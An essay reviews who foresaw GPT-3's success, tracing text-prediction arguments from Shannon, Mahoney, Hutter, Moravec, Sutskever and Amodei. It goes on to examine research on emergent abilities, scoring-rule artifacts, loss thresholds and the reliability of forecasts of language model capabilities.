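Half a year after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern recalls, researchers were hurrying to explain that they had predicted it all along. A few people had a real claim to have seen it coming. Others had made remarks so general that almost any progress in AI would have borne them out. Five questions help to tell them apart:

- Did they put the prediction in writing before the result?
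- Did they expect the progress to come from predicting text?
- Did they name the abilities that would appear, or the size of model that would be needed?
- How confident were they?
- Did anyone spend money or years of work on it?

### Guessing the next letter

The oldest argument for text prediction began as a measurement of how predictable English is. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, published it in 1951 in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. He asked someone to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and after a wrong guess he told them the right letter before they moved on to the next. In one passage, the guesser got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

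In a longer experiment, the guesser kept trying until they found each letter. When they could see the previous 100 letters, their first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Shannon calculated from such results that ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, the uncertainty of a coin toss. Later writers quote his range as 0.6 to 1.3 bits. His estimates from frequency tables were higher, at 4.14 bits per letter using single letters, about 3.3 using three-letter sequences, and 2.62 using words. People predicted letters much better than the tables did, he wrote, because anyone who speaks a language has "an enormous knowledge of the statistics of the language" without being aware of it.

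He also showed that prediction and compression are the same problem. Suppose the guesser has a twin who would make exactly the same guesses. Someone who wants to send the twin the passage needs to send only the letters that the guesser got wrong, because the twin can guess the rest. The better the twins predict, the shorter the message. Shannon was measuring English to study communication, and by knowledge of the language he meant knowledge of its words, idioms, clichés and grammar. He made no claim about AI here, though later claims about AI used his measure.

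### Text compression as a test of AI

In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999), Matt Mahoney, then at the Florida Institute of Technology, argued that predicting text takes the same knowledge of the world as passing Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. For example, answering the question "What are roses?" takes the same knowledge as predicting how a sentence that starts "Roses are" will continue. Mahoney proposed compression of a standard text as a more objective test than a conversation. The best of the seven programs he tried needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice in Wonderland*, compared with at most 1.3 for people.

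He set out the full argument in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, and a version dated August 2006 already contains the claim that ideal text compression would amount to passing Turing's test. Suppose a machine knows the probability P(s) that people would produce any string of text s, including whole conversations. For a question q and a possible answer a, it can calculate

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q),

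where qa is the question followed by the answer. If the machine draws its answers from this distribution, they will be distributed just as a person's would be, and the judge has nothing to go on. People differ from one another, but Mahoney thought that this only helps the machine, since a judge will put small oddities down to personality.

A sentence from *The Scaling Hypothesis* shows how the argument applies to a machine that is still far from ideal: "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". If a model has not learned whether Janelle is a man's or a woman's name, it gives "he" and "she" equal probabilities, and its loss on the pronoun is one bit. Learning that Janelle is usually a woman's name reduces that loss to almost zero. Training rewards lower loss, so it rewards learning this fact. The same holds for the answer to a sum or the colour of a rose.

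The sentence also shows why nobody could derive a scale or a date from the argument. It has 73 characters, so knowing about Janelle saves about 0.014 bits per character, and only in sentences where that knowledge makes a difference. A model can save far more by learning to spell, and then by learning common phrases and famous names. The argument concerns a perfect predictor and includes no quantity for text, model size or computing power, so nobody could use it to calculate how much text a model must read before names and pronouns are worth learning, or how much more before logic is. Gwern lists several ways the argument could have been correct but useless. The necessary text might not exist, or the networks might need to be unimaginably larger. Their design might stop them from improving, or they might absorb facts forever without learning to reason.

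Mahoney did try to estimate the scale needed. In *The Cost of Natural Language Modeling*, a web page about his doctoral research from around 2000, he plotted the size of more than 30 published language models against how well they predicted text, and compared the trend with Shannon's figures for people. He concluded that AI was "close to being solved" and would take between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ characters of training text. Turing had guessed in 1950, without explaining why, that 10⁹ bits of memory would be enough.

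Mahoney's calculation was the right kind, about twenty years before OpenAI's scaling laws, but his answer was far too low. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on five gigabytes of books, which is within his range, yet before fine-tuning it did worse on reading questions than a simple word-matching program. At roughly four characters per token, GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens were more than a hundred times his upper limit. Mahoney warned that it was hard to see a trend in models that many people had built in different ways. Later researchers avoided that problem by training families of models that differed only in size.

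By 2009, when he updated the *Rationale*, he was arguing against using more text. His benchmark was a gigabyte of Wikipedia, about as much language as a person takes in and produces in a lifetime. He thought that with a much larger collection, a program could judge a sentence by counting how often it occurs, without learning grammar. He called it an open question whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone, and wrote that it was "not known" whether his benchmark would lead to AI.

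Mahoney therefore does very well on the first two questions, because he put the argument in writing years ahead and named the method. But he was cautious about the outcome, and anyone who followed his advice on data would not have built GPT-2.

### The Hutter Prize

In August 2006 the AI theorist Marcus Hutter backed the same idea with a prize of 50,000 euros for compressing 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, offered to advance AI, as Baldrson reported in *Compress Wikipedia and Win AI Prize*. Hutter had proved that an ideal agent should look for the shortest program that explains everything it has observed, and assume that the world runs on that program. On the prize's official page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, he writes that the ultimate compressor of Wikipedia should "understand" all human knowledge.

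His FAQ, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, includes an example text with missing words. One missing word is the number of kinds of "character reference" used on web pages, and the text lists the kinds right after the blank, so anyone who can count them can fill in "two". Other blanks require some grammar, and a few require knowledge of web design.

The rules of the contest, however, favour small programs. Hutter adds the size of the program to the size of the compressed file, because otherwise a contestant could hide the whole text inside the program. Any parameters trained in advance therefore count towards the total. According to *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern's website, a model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text before the savings made up for its extra size. The contest now uses one gigabyte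 of text. Entrants may use only one processor core, less than 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processors.

Hutter had decent reasons for these limits. He wanted to reward ideas rather than whoever could afford the most hardware, and one of his most successful contestants had to cycle twenty minutes to reach a computer with 512 megabytes of memory. But although he staked his money on text prediction, the limits kept contestants from testing very large predictors, the one approach that was about to work. According to the essay, the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI after twenty years.

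Compression programs have since reached the range of Shannon's human guessers. Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) describes one that took second place on Mahoney's benchmark. It reduces a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105 million, including the decoder, or 0.84 bits per byte. The comparison with Shannon is rough, because the file contains a lot of easily predicted formatting code. Still, the program's network has only 163 million parameters, not many more than GPT-1. Tommy He calls compression of a single file a limited measure of intelligence. A program can evidently make up for much of its lack of understanding, and get a low average, by being very good at predicting formatting, names and stock phrases.

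### The last fraction of a bit

In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011), Ronan Collobert and his colleagues came very close to the method that later worked. The best simple n-gram models at the time needed 1.46 bits per character, about 0.2 more than the estimates for people. The researchers asked whether a program could learn English grammar "and the nature of the world" by closing that gap.

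*The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes their question to support the argument from prediction, but the quotation stops just before their discouraging answer. They thought that the task would need high-capacity models, and that measuring such small improvements reliably might take "prohibitively large training sets". They also objected that the loss depends mostly on the most frequent phrases, while someone learning grammar needs the rare but correct ones just as much.

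So they trained their network on a different task. They took eleven-word windows of text from Wikipedia, replaced the middle word in each, and adjusted the network to score the original higher than the altered version. Training took seven weeks on a total of 852 million words. They then used what the network had learned about individual words as the starting point for networks that labelled parts of sentences. The score for finding the names of people, places and organisations rose from 81.5 to 88.7. Adding more unlabelled text had helped a little, and they expected that still more would help further.

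Seven years before GPT-1, this team had pretrained on raw text, improved results on several tasks and seen a sign that more text was better. They had also considered training on the probability of the next word, but rejected it for sensible reasons. Their worry about frequent phrases still persists. When Patel asked Amodei in 2023 what he would blame if scaling stopped working, Amodei named the same weakness. He said the loss might concentrate on the surface of a text and give too little weight to the few tokens that matter.

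Belief in compression could even count against large models. If the model is counted as part of the compressed message, a larger model must compress the data better to justify its size. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011), a book that argues for compression as the foundation of science, complains that many language models have large numbers of parameters and "are therefore probably overfitting the data".

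None of these people had a measured relation between loss and computing power. Once OpenAI had published one, others could estimate the cost implied by Mahoney's argument. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains a method that converts loss into the length of text a machine can produce before a judge identifies it as a machine. By this method, a GPT model that could write whole science papers indistinguishable from a person's would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. A model can be useful, or do things nobody expected of it, long before it reaches that standard.

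### Forecasts from computing power

Other people forecast when AI would arrive without saying how. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, argued in 1998 that AI research had "marked time" for 30 of its first 50 years because its computers were too weak. He reasoned that physicists would get to use the first supercomputers powerful enough for AI, so AI would have to wait until that much computing power became cheap. *The Scaling Hypothesis* interprets his curves as predicting that a machine costing about $1,000 would match a lizard or a mouse in the 2010s and a human in the 2020s.

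Moravec made a written forecast with dates, and the dates look good. The breakthrough in image recognition that set off the boom in neural networks came in 2012, on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. But his curves track the price of computing, and they would have fitted equally well if the successful method had been a simulated brain or a robot that learned by moving around. He can claim to have anticipated the timing, but not what a language model would be able to do after learning from web pages.

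Shane Legg's career shows that such a forecast doesn't determine which approach a lab will take. By Gwern's account, Legg made accurate predictions in 2009 from the growth of computing power and expected human-level AI around 2028. He then co-founded DeepMind, which did not build GPT-3 even though it had more money and computers than OpenAI. Gwern, judging from the outside, thinks DeepMind's leaders expected to have to invent the right algorithm for each part of the mind, using large computers to search for them.

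Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, popularised forecasts like Moravec's. Dario Amodei read Kurzweil around 2005 but decided that the AI of the day was nowhere near what he predicted. A working neural network in 2012 finally persuaded Amodei to enter the field.

### Conviction without a forecast

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is most often credited with having anticipated the result. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes him as saying that the ideas already existed, and that the field lacked data, computing power and "conviction" that the combination would work. He said this in retrospect, and the data he mentions is "supervised", meaning labelled by people. The remark therefore describes the 2012 image recognition work he took part in better than it describes GPT-3.

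Some evidence of Sutskever's earlier view comes from Amodei, who told Patel that they met just before OpenAI started and that one of the first things Sutskever told him was, "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that a network will learn if researchers give it good data and enough room and avoid numerical blunders. This is a memory of a conversation, and the remark was about all kinds of networks and data. Sutskever was also among those surprised by the sentiment unit in 2017.

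He scores highest on the last of the five questions because he and his colleagues at OpenAI did the work. They were often surprised themselves. Wojciech Zaremba, another co-founder, remembers people there suggesting that reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) might be a dead end. He calls it "a big surprise" that existing methods could master the video game Dota 2 once they had enough computing power.

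Jeremy Howard's claim is narrower and easier to check. He has said that he created ULMFiT because he thought the right way to make generally capable language systems was to pretrain a language model on a large general collection of text and then fine-tune it. He gave this account years later, but the method published in 2018 matches it. He also says that Alec Radford told him that year that the ULMFiT paper had been a revelation and that Radford had started work on GPT straight away. Howard did not foresee that a larger model would do tasks without fine-tuning. He still considers the excitement about that part of GPT-2 a wrong turn, since ChatGPT needed fine-tuning after all.

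In March 2019, a month after GPT-2, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers keep trying to build their own knowledge into AI systems, and that over the long run this loses to general methods that exploit growing computing power, as it had in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The essay drew this lesson from past cases, recommended two general methods, search and learning, and gave no model sizes or dates, though people now often cite it as a prediction of large language models.

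Sutton doesn't seem to want credit for anticipating the result. Patel, who interviewed him in 2025, describes him as very unconvinced by language models. Patel paraphrases the objection, warning that this may not be quite Sutton's view, as saying that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. On this view, AI companies are scaling the wrong thing. Someone can consistently believe that computing power beats hand-built knowledge and that predicting human text is a poor way to use that power.

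### The "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei's claim is the most detailed. At Baidu, where he worked on speech recognition from 2014, his job was to build the best system he could, with plenty of data and graphics processors. He added layers, trained for longer, varied the amount of data and saw the same regular improvement each time. He calls this beginner's luck, because a young academic has to come up with something clever and new, whereas he was free to try different settings. At first he assumed that the pattern held only for speech. By 2017 he had seen it in Dota and robotics too.

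He then wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". As he described it to Patel in 2026, its message was that clever techniques matter very little compared with a short list of things, of which he thinks there were seven:

1. the amount of raw computing power
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range
4. the length of training
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
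6. and 7. technical measures that keep the numbers inside the network stable.

This is a good description of what OpenAI went on to do, especially the third item, since broad text was one of the main differences between GPT-1 and GPT-2. But Amodei gave the description about eight years later, and the document's date is uncertain. He says that he has held the hypothesis since 2017, but also that GPT-1, which came out in June 2018, had just been released when he wrote the document. Both dates are before GPT-2 and GPT-3, but only the earlier one is before anyone had seen a pretrained transformer do well on a range of tasks. If he wrote it after GPT-1, he had just seen the result that he says convinced him about language.

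Amodei also says that the document treated language models as one example among several, along with robotics and game-playing systems. He had thought in the abstract that a program cannot predict the end of "two plus two equals" without arithmetic, or the end of a story about who saw what without some grasp of what the characters believe. Mahoney had made the same argument earlier, but Amodei seems to be the first person in this history to combine it with evidence that bigger networks keep improving.

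Even so, when he saw the scaling results for language in 2019, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that they would lead where he hoped. He believed almost everyone else's estimate was much lower, but even he would have been only mildly surprised if scaling had failed.

Amodei told Patel that he "was not prescient" about the odd mixture of skills in later models. When he looked at GPT-3 in 2020, he felt that it had already captured the essence of language. He expected further scaling to work but wondered whether adding reinforcement learning, perhaps as much of it as there had been pretraining, would be more efficient. Pretraining alone then continued to produce larger gains than he had expected. He had also pictured intelligence as a single scale, with a village idiot and Einstein close together, but found that models reach human level in different skills at different times. He estimates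 that about 10% of his theoretical predictions have been right, and thinks that this is enough to stand out.

### Hindsight and forgotten failures

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern makes two claims about foresight that are hard to reconcile. He calls the progress of the 2010s "unsurprising and easily predicted" for anyone who had listened to the right people, including Moravec, Legg, Sutskever and Amodei. But he also asks whether anyone had predicted, quantitatively, that the abilities would appear where they did, and answers, "Not that I know of." He adds in a footnote that nobody is on record as having successfully predicted the specific abilities of GPT-2 or GPT-3.

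The second statement is more useful, because it was much harder to know in advance who the right people were. Gwern admits that when he became interested in AI in 2004, the believers in scale sounded to him like numerologists. His doubt was reasonable, because confident people with a theory of intelligence were common and most of them were wrong, though interviewers rarely ask those people how they became so sure. By 2006 the builders of Cyc had spent 22 years writing common sense into a computer by hand, with at least as much conviction as anyone at OpenAI. Some failed approaches even relied on computing power. Gwern was once very keen on programs that search automatically for better network designs, but he later decided that the effort would have been better spent on making a standard network larger.

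This kind of selection makes conviction look more reliable than it was. If a hundred researchers each back a different idea and one idea works, its backer will have been confident, early and right, and will be able to explain why. The explanation may be true, but the success is weak evidence for it. A written argument that others could have checked at the time deserves more weight, which is a reason to rate Mahoney above Sutskever as a forecaster, though Sutskever did far more to produce the result.

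The pieces of a good forecast existed before GPT-3. Mahoney had a reason to expect that better prediction would produce abilities, Moravec had rough dates for cheap computing, and researchers at Baidu and then OpenAI had curves showing how error fell with scale. Hardly anyone had all of these pieces at once, and even someone who did could not have predicted that models would learn arithmetic somewhere between 7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

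Gwern suggests looking at the actions of those who claimed afterwards that GPT-3's results had been obvious. A laboratory that had expected them, and had the money, would have had every reason to build such a model first, or at least to start on one as soon as the paper appeared. By his count, as of 26 October 2020, five months after the paper, nobody else had published a comparable model with more than 17 billion parameters, the size Microsoft had reached before GPT-3 came out.

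## Why abilities were harder to foresee than prediction error

Arithmetic was one of several abilities that appeared with little warning. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued that large language models have highly predictable loss but unpredictable abilities. The team at Anthropic included Kaplan, Brown and Amodei, who had helped establish the loss curves at OpenAI and had no reason to play them down.

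They compared the problem to weather forecasting, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Any one task makes up a tiny part of what a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average loss hardly moves. Suppose that answers to sums make up one token in 100,000 of the text, and that a model that can't add treats all ten digits as equally likely. Learning to add lowers its loss on those tokens from 2.3 to almost zero, but its average loss by only about 0.00002. The two curves that OpenAI published in 2020 give predictions of GPT-3's loss that differ by about 0.03, over a thousand times as much, and the forecast still counts as a success.

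Besides GPT-3's arithmetic, Ganguli and colleagues pointed to DeepMind's Gopher models. Those with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on the MMLU exam questions, where guessing gets 25%, but the model with 280 billion scored 60%. A Google model that writes programs improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, up to 68 billion parameters. When Google enlarged it to 138 billion, the share of its programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13%. A company could therefore be confident that a larger budget would produce a better model without knowing which abilities would improve.

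### Abilities that appear at a certain size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called these jumps emergent abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would miss them. On a chart of score against model size, the score stays near chance up to some point and then rises well above it.

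"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes the multiple-choice test MMLU among its examples of tasks that only larger models could do better than chance. In three families of models, those with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while those with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Another example is judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, on which GPT-3 had scored no better than chance. Brown and colleagues had suggested trying a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM reads only from left to right, as GPT-3 does, but it scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, so greater scale was enough without the change in design.

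Some training and prompting methods also helped only large models. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer beat ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on written instructions hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. A team that first tried either method on small models would have had good reason to drop it.

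Abilities do not appear at a fixed model size. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 scored close to chance with 175 billion. They thought better training text might be one reason. Another team soon got a model with 11 billion parameters to benefit from instruction training. The wording of the prompt also matters, as GPT-3's results on the word-meaning test had shown. The thresholds for one family of models are therefore a poor guide to those for the next.

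### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Wei and colleagues warned that strict scoring can hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks where scores jumped suddenly, the models' loss on the correct answers was already falling at sizes where scores were still close to chance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo at Stanford developed this warning into a general explanation of such jumps in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023).

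Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, the answer has L tokens, and errors are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is

p^L = e^(−L × loss per token).

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives the following figures.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
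| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

When a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.8, its average number of errors in a ten-token answer falls from five to two, but its share of perfect answers rises from almost zero to 11%. Eliminating most of the remaining errors raises that share to 90%. A small test makes early progress even harder to see. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred questions, and a researcher may conclude that it lacks the ability altogether.

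Errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model tends to make several mistakes in the same answer, more of its answers will be perfect than the formula predicts. The curve will still bend, though less sharply.

They tested the explanation on the four GPT-3 models then available from OpenAI, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on the longer answers jumped between model sizes. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them, performance improved smoothly. They then generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance.

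For other companies' models, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely mostly on published results. Researchers had marked by hand which BIG-Bench results showed a jump, and more than 92% of these jumps occurred under two of the 39 scoring rules. One rule requires an exact match, and the other gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. This percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use those two rules, because many jumps will occur under a widely used rule whatever causes them. Schaeffer's team also pointed out that BIG-Bench offers many chances to find a jump by accident, since its roughly 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families make nearly 90,000 combinations.

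Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar result with small transformers that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if a model classified every character in a set correctly.

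### What a user still notices

These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump on its own. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some of the reported emergent abilities were products of measurement, but they did not conclude that language models cannot have such abilities.

In *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (Quanta Magazine, 2024), Koyejo and several other researchers discuss whether models should get partial credit for answers that are close. The article gives the example of 100 + 278, for which 376 is a much better answer than −9.34. Jason Wei has argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Partial credit is the better measure for someone studying how models learn, since it reveals progress that exact scoring hides. But someone adding up an invoice has no use for 376. A program that gets 11% of its answers right is useless to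 that person, while one that gets 90% right may be worth using with some checking. For someone who gave up on a small model and later tried a large one, the ability is new, however smoothly the underlying probabilities changed.

Tianshi Li of Northeastern University objected that the Stanford argument can't be used to predict which scores will jump or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. Forecasting a strict score from the formula requires choosing the task in advance, measuring the probabilities that small models assign to the correct answers, and knowing how those probabilities will change with scale. By 2020 nobody had done this for most of the tasks OpenAI would test GPT-3 on.

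The formula also explains little about multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single token. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic told Quanta that jumps remain in some one-step tasks and under some continuous measures.

### Loss instead of size

Some of the confusion came from plotting abilities against model size. Size alone is a poor measure of how far training has got, as Chinchilla had shown by outperforming the much larger Gopher. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted scores against loss instead.

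Researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 tasks. Models of different sizes had nearly the same scores when they had the same loss. For example, a large model early in training answered quiz questions about as well as a small model that reached the same loss late in training. The researchers then trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts of text and saw the same pattern. Points they read off Meta's published charts for its LLaMA models also mostly fell on a single curve relating loss to score.

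On eight of the tasks, scores improved from the beginning as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. On these, every model stayed at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. If loss follows a power law in the number of parameters N, with the amount of text fixed,

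L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α,

then a threshold η in the loss corresponds to a threshold in model size:

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

This reproduces the jumps that Wei and colleagues described, without assuming that anything unusual happens to the loss at that size.

Du and colleagues also checked whether their threshold came from the scoring rule. They measured the probability that the models gave to the correct option on the two exams. This measure can rise by any small amount, but it too stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold but stayed at or above 0.75, which a model can score without knowing anything by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that jumps in another family of models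 disappeared when they used the Brier score. Du's result suggests caution about this, since a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in wrong answers.

The threshold of 2.2 applies only to the training text and tokenization that Du and colleagues used. They could locate it because some of their models had crossed it. None of the 28 smaller models did, so anyone with only those models would have seen four flat lines. The researchers cautioned that further thresholds might not exist at larger scales.

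According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, the choice of measure explains only some of the reported jumps in ability, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside networks during training.

### Luck in a single training run

Chance can also cause jumps in ability. Training starts from random parameter values, and companies usually train a very large model only once. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks the results fell into two groups, with some models learning the task and others of the same size failing. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size.

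Suppose 30% of training runs produce an ability at one model size and 60% do at the next size up. A laboratory that trains one model of each size may well see a failure followed by a success and call it a threshold, while another laboratory doing the same could see two successes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* describes a 2026 experiment with ten runs at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. An ability appeared abruptly when a model learned to attend to the parts of the text that the task depended on, and the timing varied from run to run. These models are tiny by current standards, and it's unclear how much luck matters at the scale of GPT-3. Where luck does matter, even a perfect formula could give only the probability that the next model will have an ability.

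### Forecasting a score that has not moved

When every existing model scores no better than chance on a task, there is no upward trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a partial solution in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes its score start to rise at a higher loss, which weaker models can reach, and more fine-tuning examples raise that loss further. The researchers fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples, then extended the trend back towards zero examples to estimate the loss at which scores would start to rise without fine-tuning.

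They described each curve as flat and then rising in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's loss, B is the score at chance level, A is the steepness of the rise and E is the loss at which the rise begins. They then fitted a formula for how E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

Setting D to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt gives the forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

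They fitted the formulas to copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true loss, which was their standard for success. This margin is fairly generous, because in a later experiment they found that a reduction of 0.15 corresponded to a model with more than four times as many parameters.

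They then left out the best of the small models to find out how early the method would have worked. The method could predict the rise on MMLU and GSM8K from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. On two easier tests, of common sense and grammar, it needed models trained with about half. GPT-3 took over 13 times as much compute as the next largest model in its family, so a method that works fourfold ahead would not have been enough to predict GPT-3's abilities from the smaller models.

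Meta's LLaMA 2 models, which had up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. Snell and colleagues also used their method to predict that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this forecast because Meta had not trained a much larger model on the same text.

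Performance can be predicted much further ahead once a score has begun to rise. Snell and colleagues contrast their own predictions, which extended to models with four times the compute, with OpenAI's work on GPT-4, which forecast performance from models with a thousandth of the compute. Those smaller models already had the abilities being forecast to some degree.

### How reliable the forecasts are

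Even after scores on a task have started to move, they often don't improve smoothly as loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project that had related loss to performance. Scores improved smoothly enough to fit the expected curve on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, as loss fell, scores got worse, rose and then dropped, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

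The result for a single task could also depend on details of the experiment. Scores on a set of common-sense questions rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices. One project's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal a trend on a set of yes-or-no questions. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web pages, the better of two training collections appeared to be the worse one.

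Du and colleagues found orderly curves partly because they used the same training text throughout. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training text stays the same, even when the size and design of the network change. Companies, however, usually change their training text from one generation to the next. Lourie and colleagues drew their data from only two projects, and they acknowledge that better methods may make the forecasts more reliable.

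In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked the more practical question of what score a developer can reach with a given pretraining budget, after all the further training that companies now do. They collected results for about 7,000 models on six tests and fitted an S-shaped curve to the upper edge of the scores, so that about 98% of the models at each level of compute would fall below it. At 10²⁴ operations, about three times GPT-3's training compute, the curve gives a score of 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

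The researchers tested the curves by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the target. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, new models kept scoring above the curve. The estimated best score on these problems for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The early mathematics curve would have been a badly wrong estimate of the limit for small models, because developers found much better ways to train them.

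These forecasts are useful for planning, but they don't address the hardest part of the problem. The tests from one period to the next covered only the range of compute common to both periods, so they did not show whether the curve could predict the performance of a model larger than any before it. Zhang and colleagues found that they could draw nearly the same curves with about a fifth of the testing, or a twentieth on some tests. Their method still needs scores from existing models, so it cannot predict an ability that nobody has thought to measure.

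### What the curves could have told someone in 2020

A reader who trusted OpenAI's scaling laws in January 2020 could have forecast GPT-3's loss correctly. To forecast its accuracy on two-digit addition, the reader would also have needed to know how accuracy depends on loss, and results from smaller models would have shown only that accuracy was low and rising slowly. Partial credit for partly correct answers might have revealed progress earlier, if someone had thought to test addition and score it that way.

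OpenAI's published loss curves did not show which tasks GPT-3 would be able to do, and forecasting an ability would have required someone to think of the task first. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a whole area of competence can remain unknown until someone types an input that calls for it. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-play, and players found that they could steer it to any other subject. Engineers normally build specialised systems to recommend products, but Ganguli's team was surprised to find that larger language models became increasingly able to do this with almost no relevant training data.

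## Recorded forecasts compared with results, 2016 to 2026

From 2016 onwards, researchers and professional forecasters wrote down dates and probabilities for many tasks, though they could only make forecasts for tasks they had thought of. These forecasts are a more reliable record of what people expected than interviews given years later. They concern abilities and timing, not prediction error.

### Dates from the experts

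AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked machine learning researchers when computers will reach particular milestones. According to *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 review of such forecasts in Planned Obsolescence, the answers from 2016 were reasonably well calibrated overall, but progress in games and robotics was slower than the researchers had expected, while progress in language, including programming, was faster. They expected a program that could write simple algorithms in Python, such as the sorting method quicksort, in about 2026, but it arrived in 2021.

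The researchers both overestimated and underestimated progress, so general caution cannot explain their errors. They misjudged which areas would advance fastest, and progress exceeded their expectations in the area where companies had been training ever larger models on text.

AI Impacts repeated the survey with about 700 researchers in mid-2022, two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT. This time the forecasts were less accurate. The researchers thought it would take years before AI could write an essay for a high school history class, or answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert using a search engine. According to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. Deciding whether a program answers "better than an expert" takes some judgement, but the essay forecast was clearly wrong.

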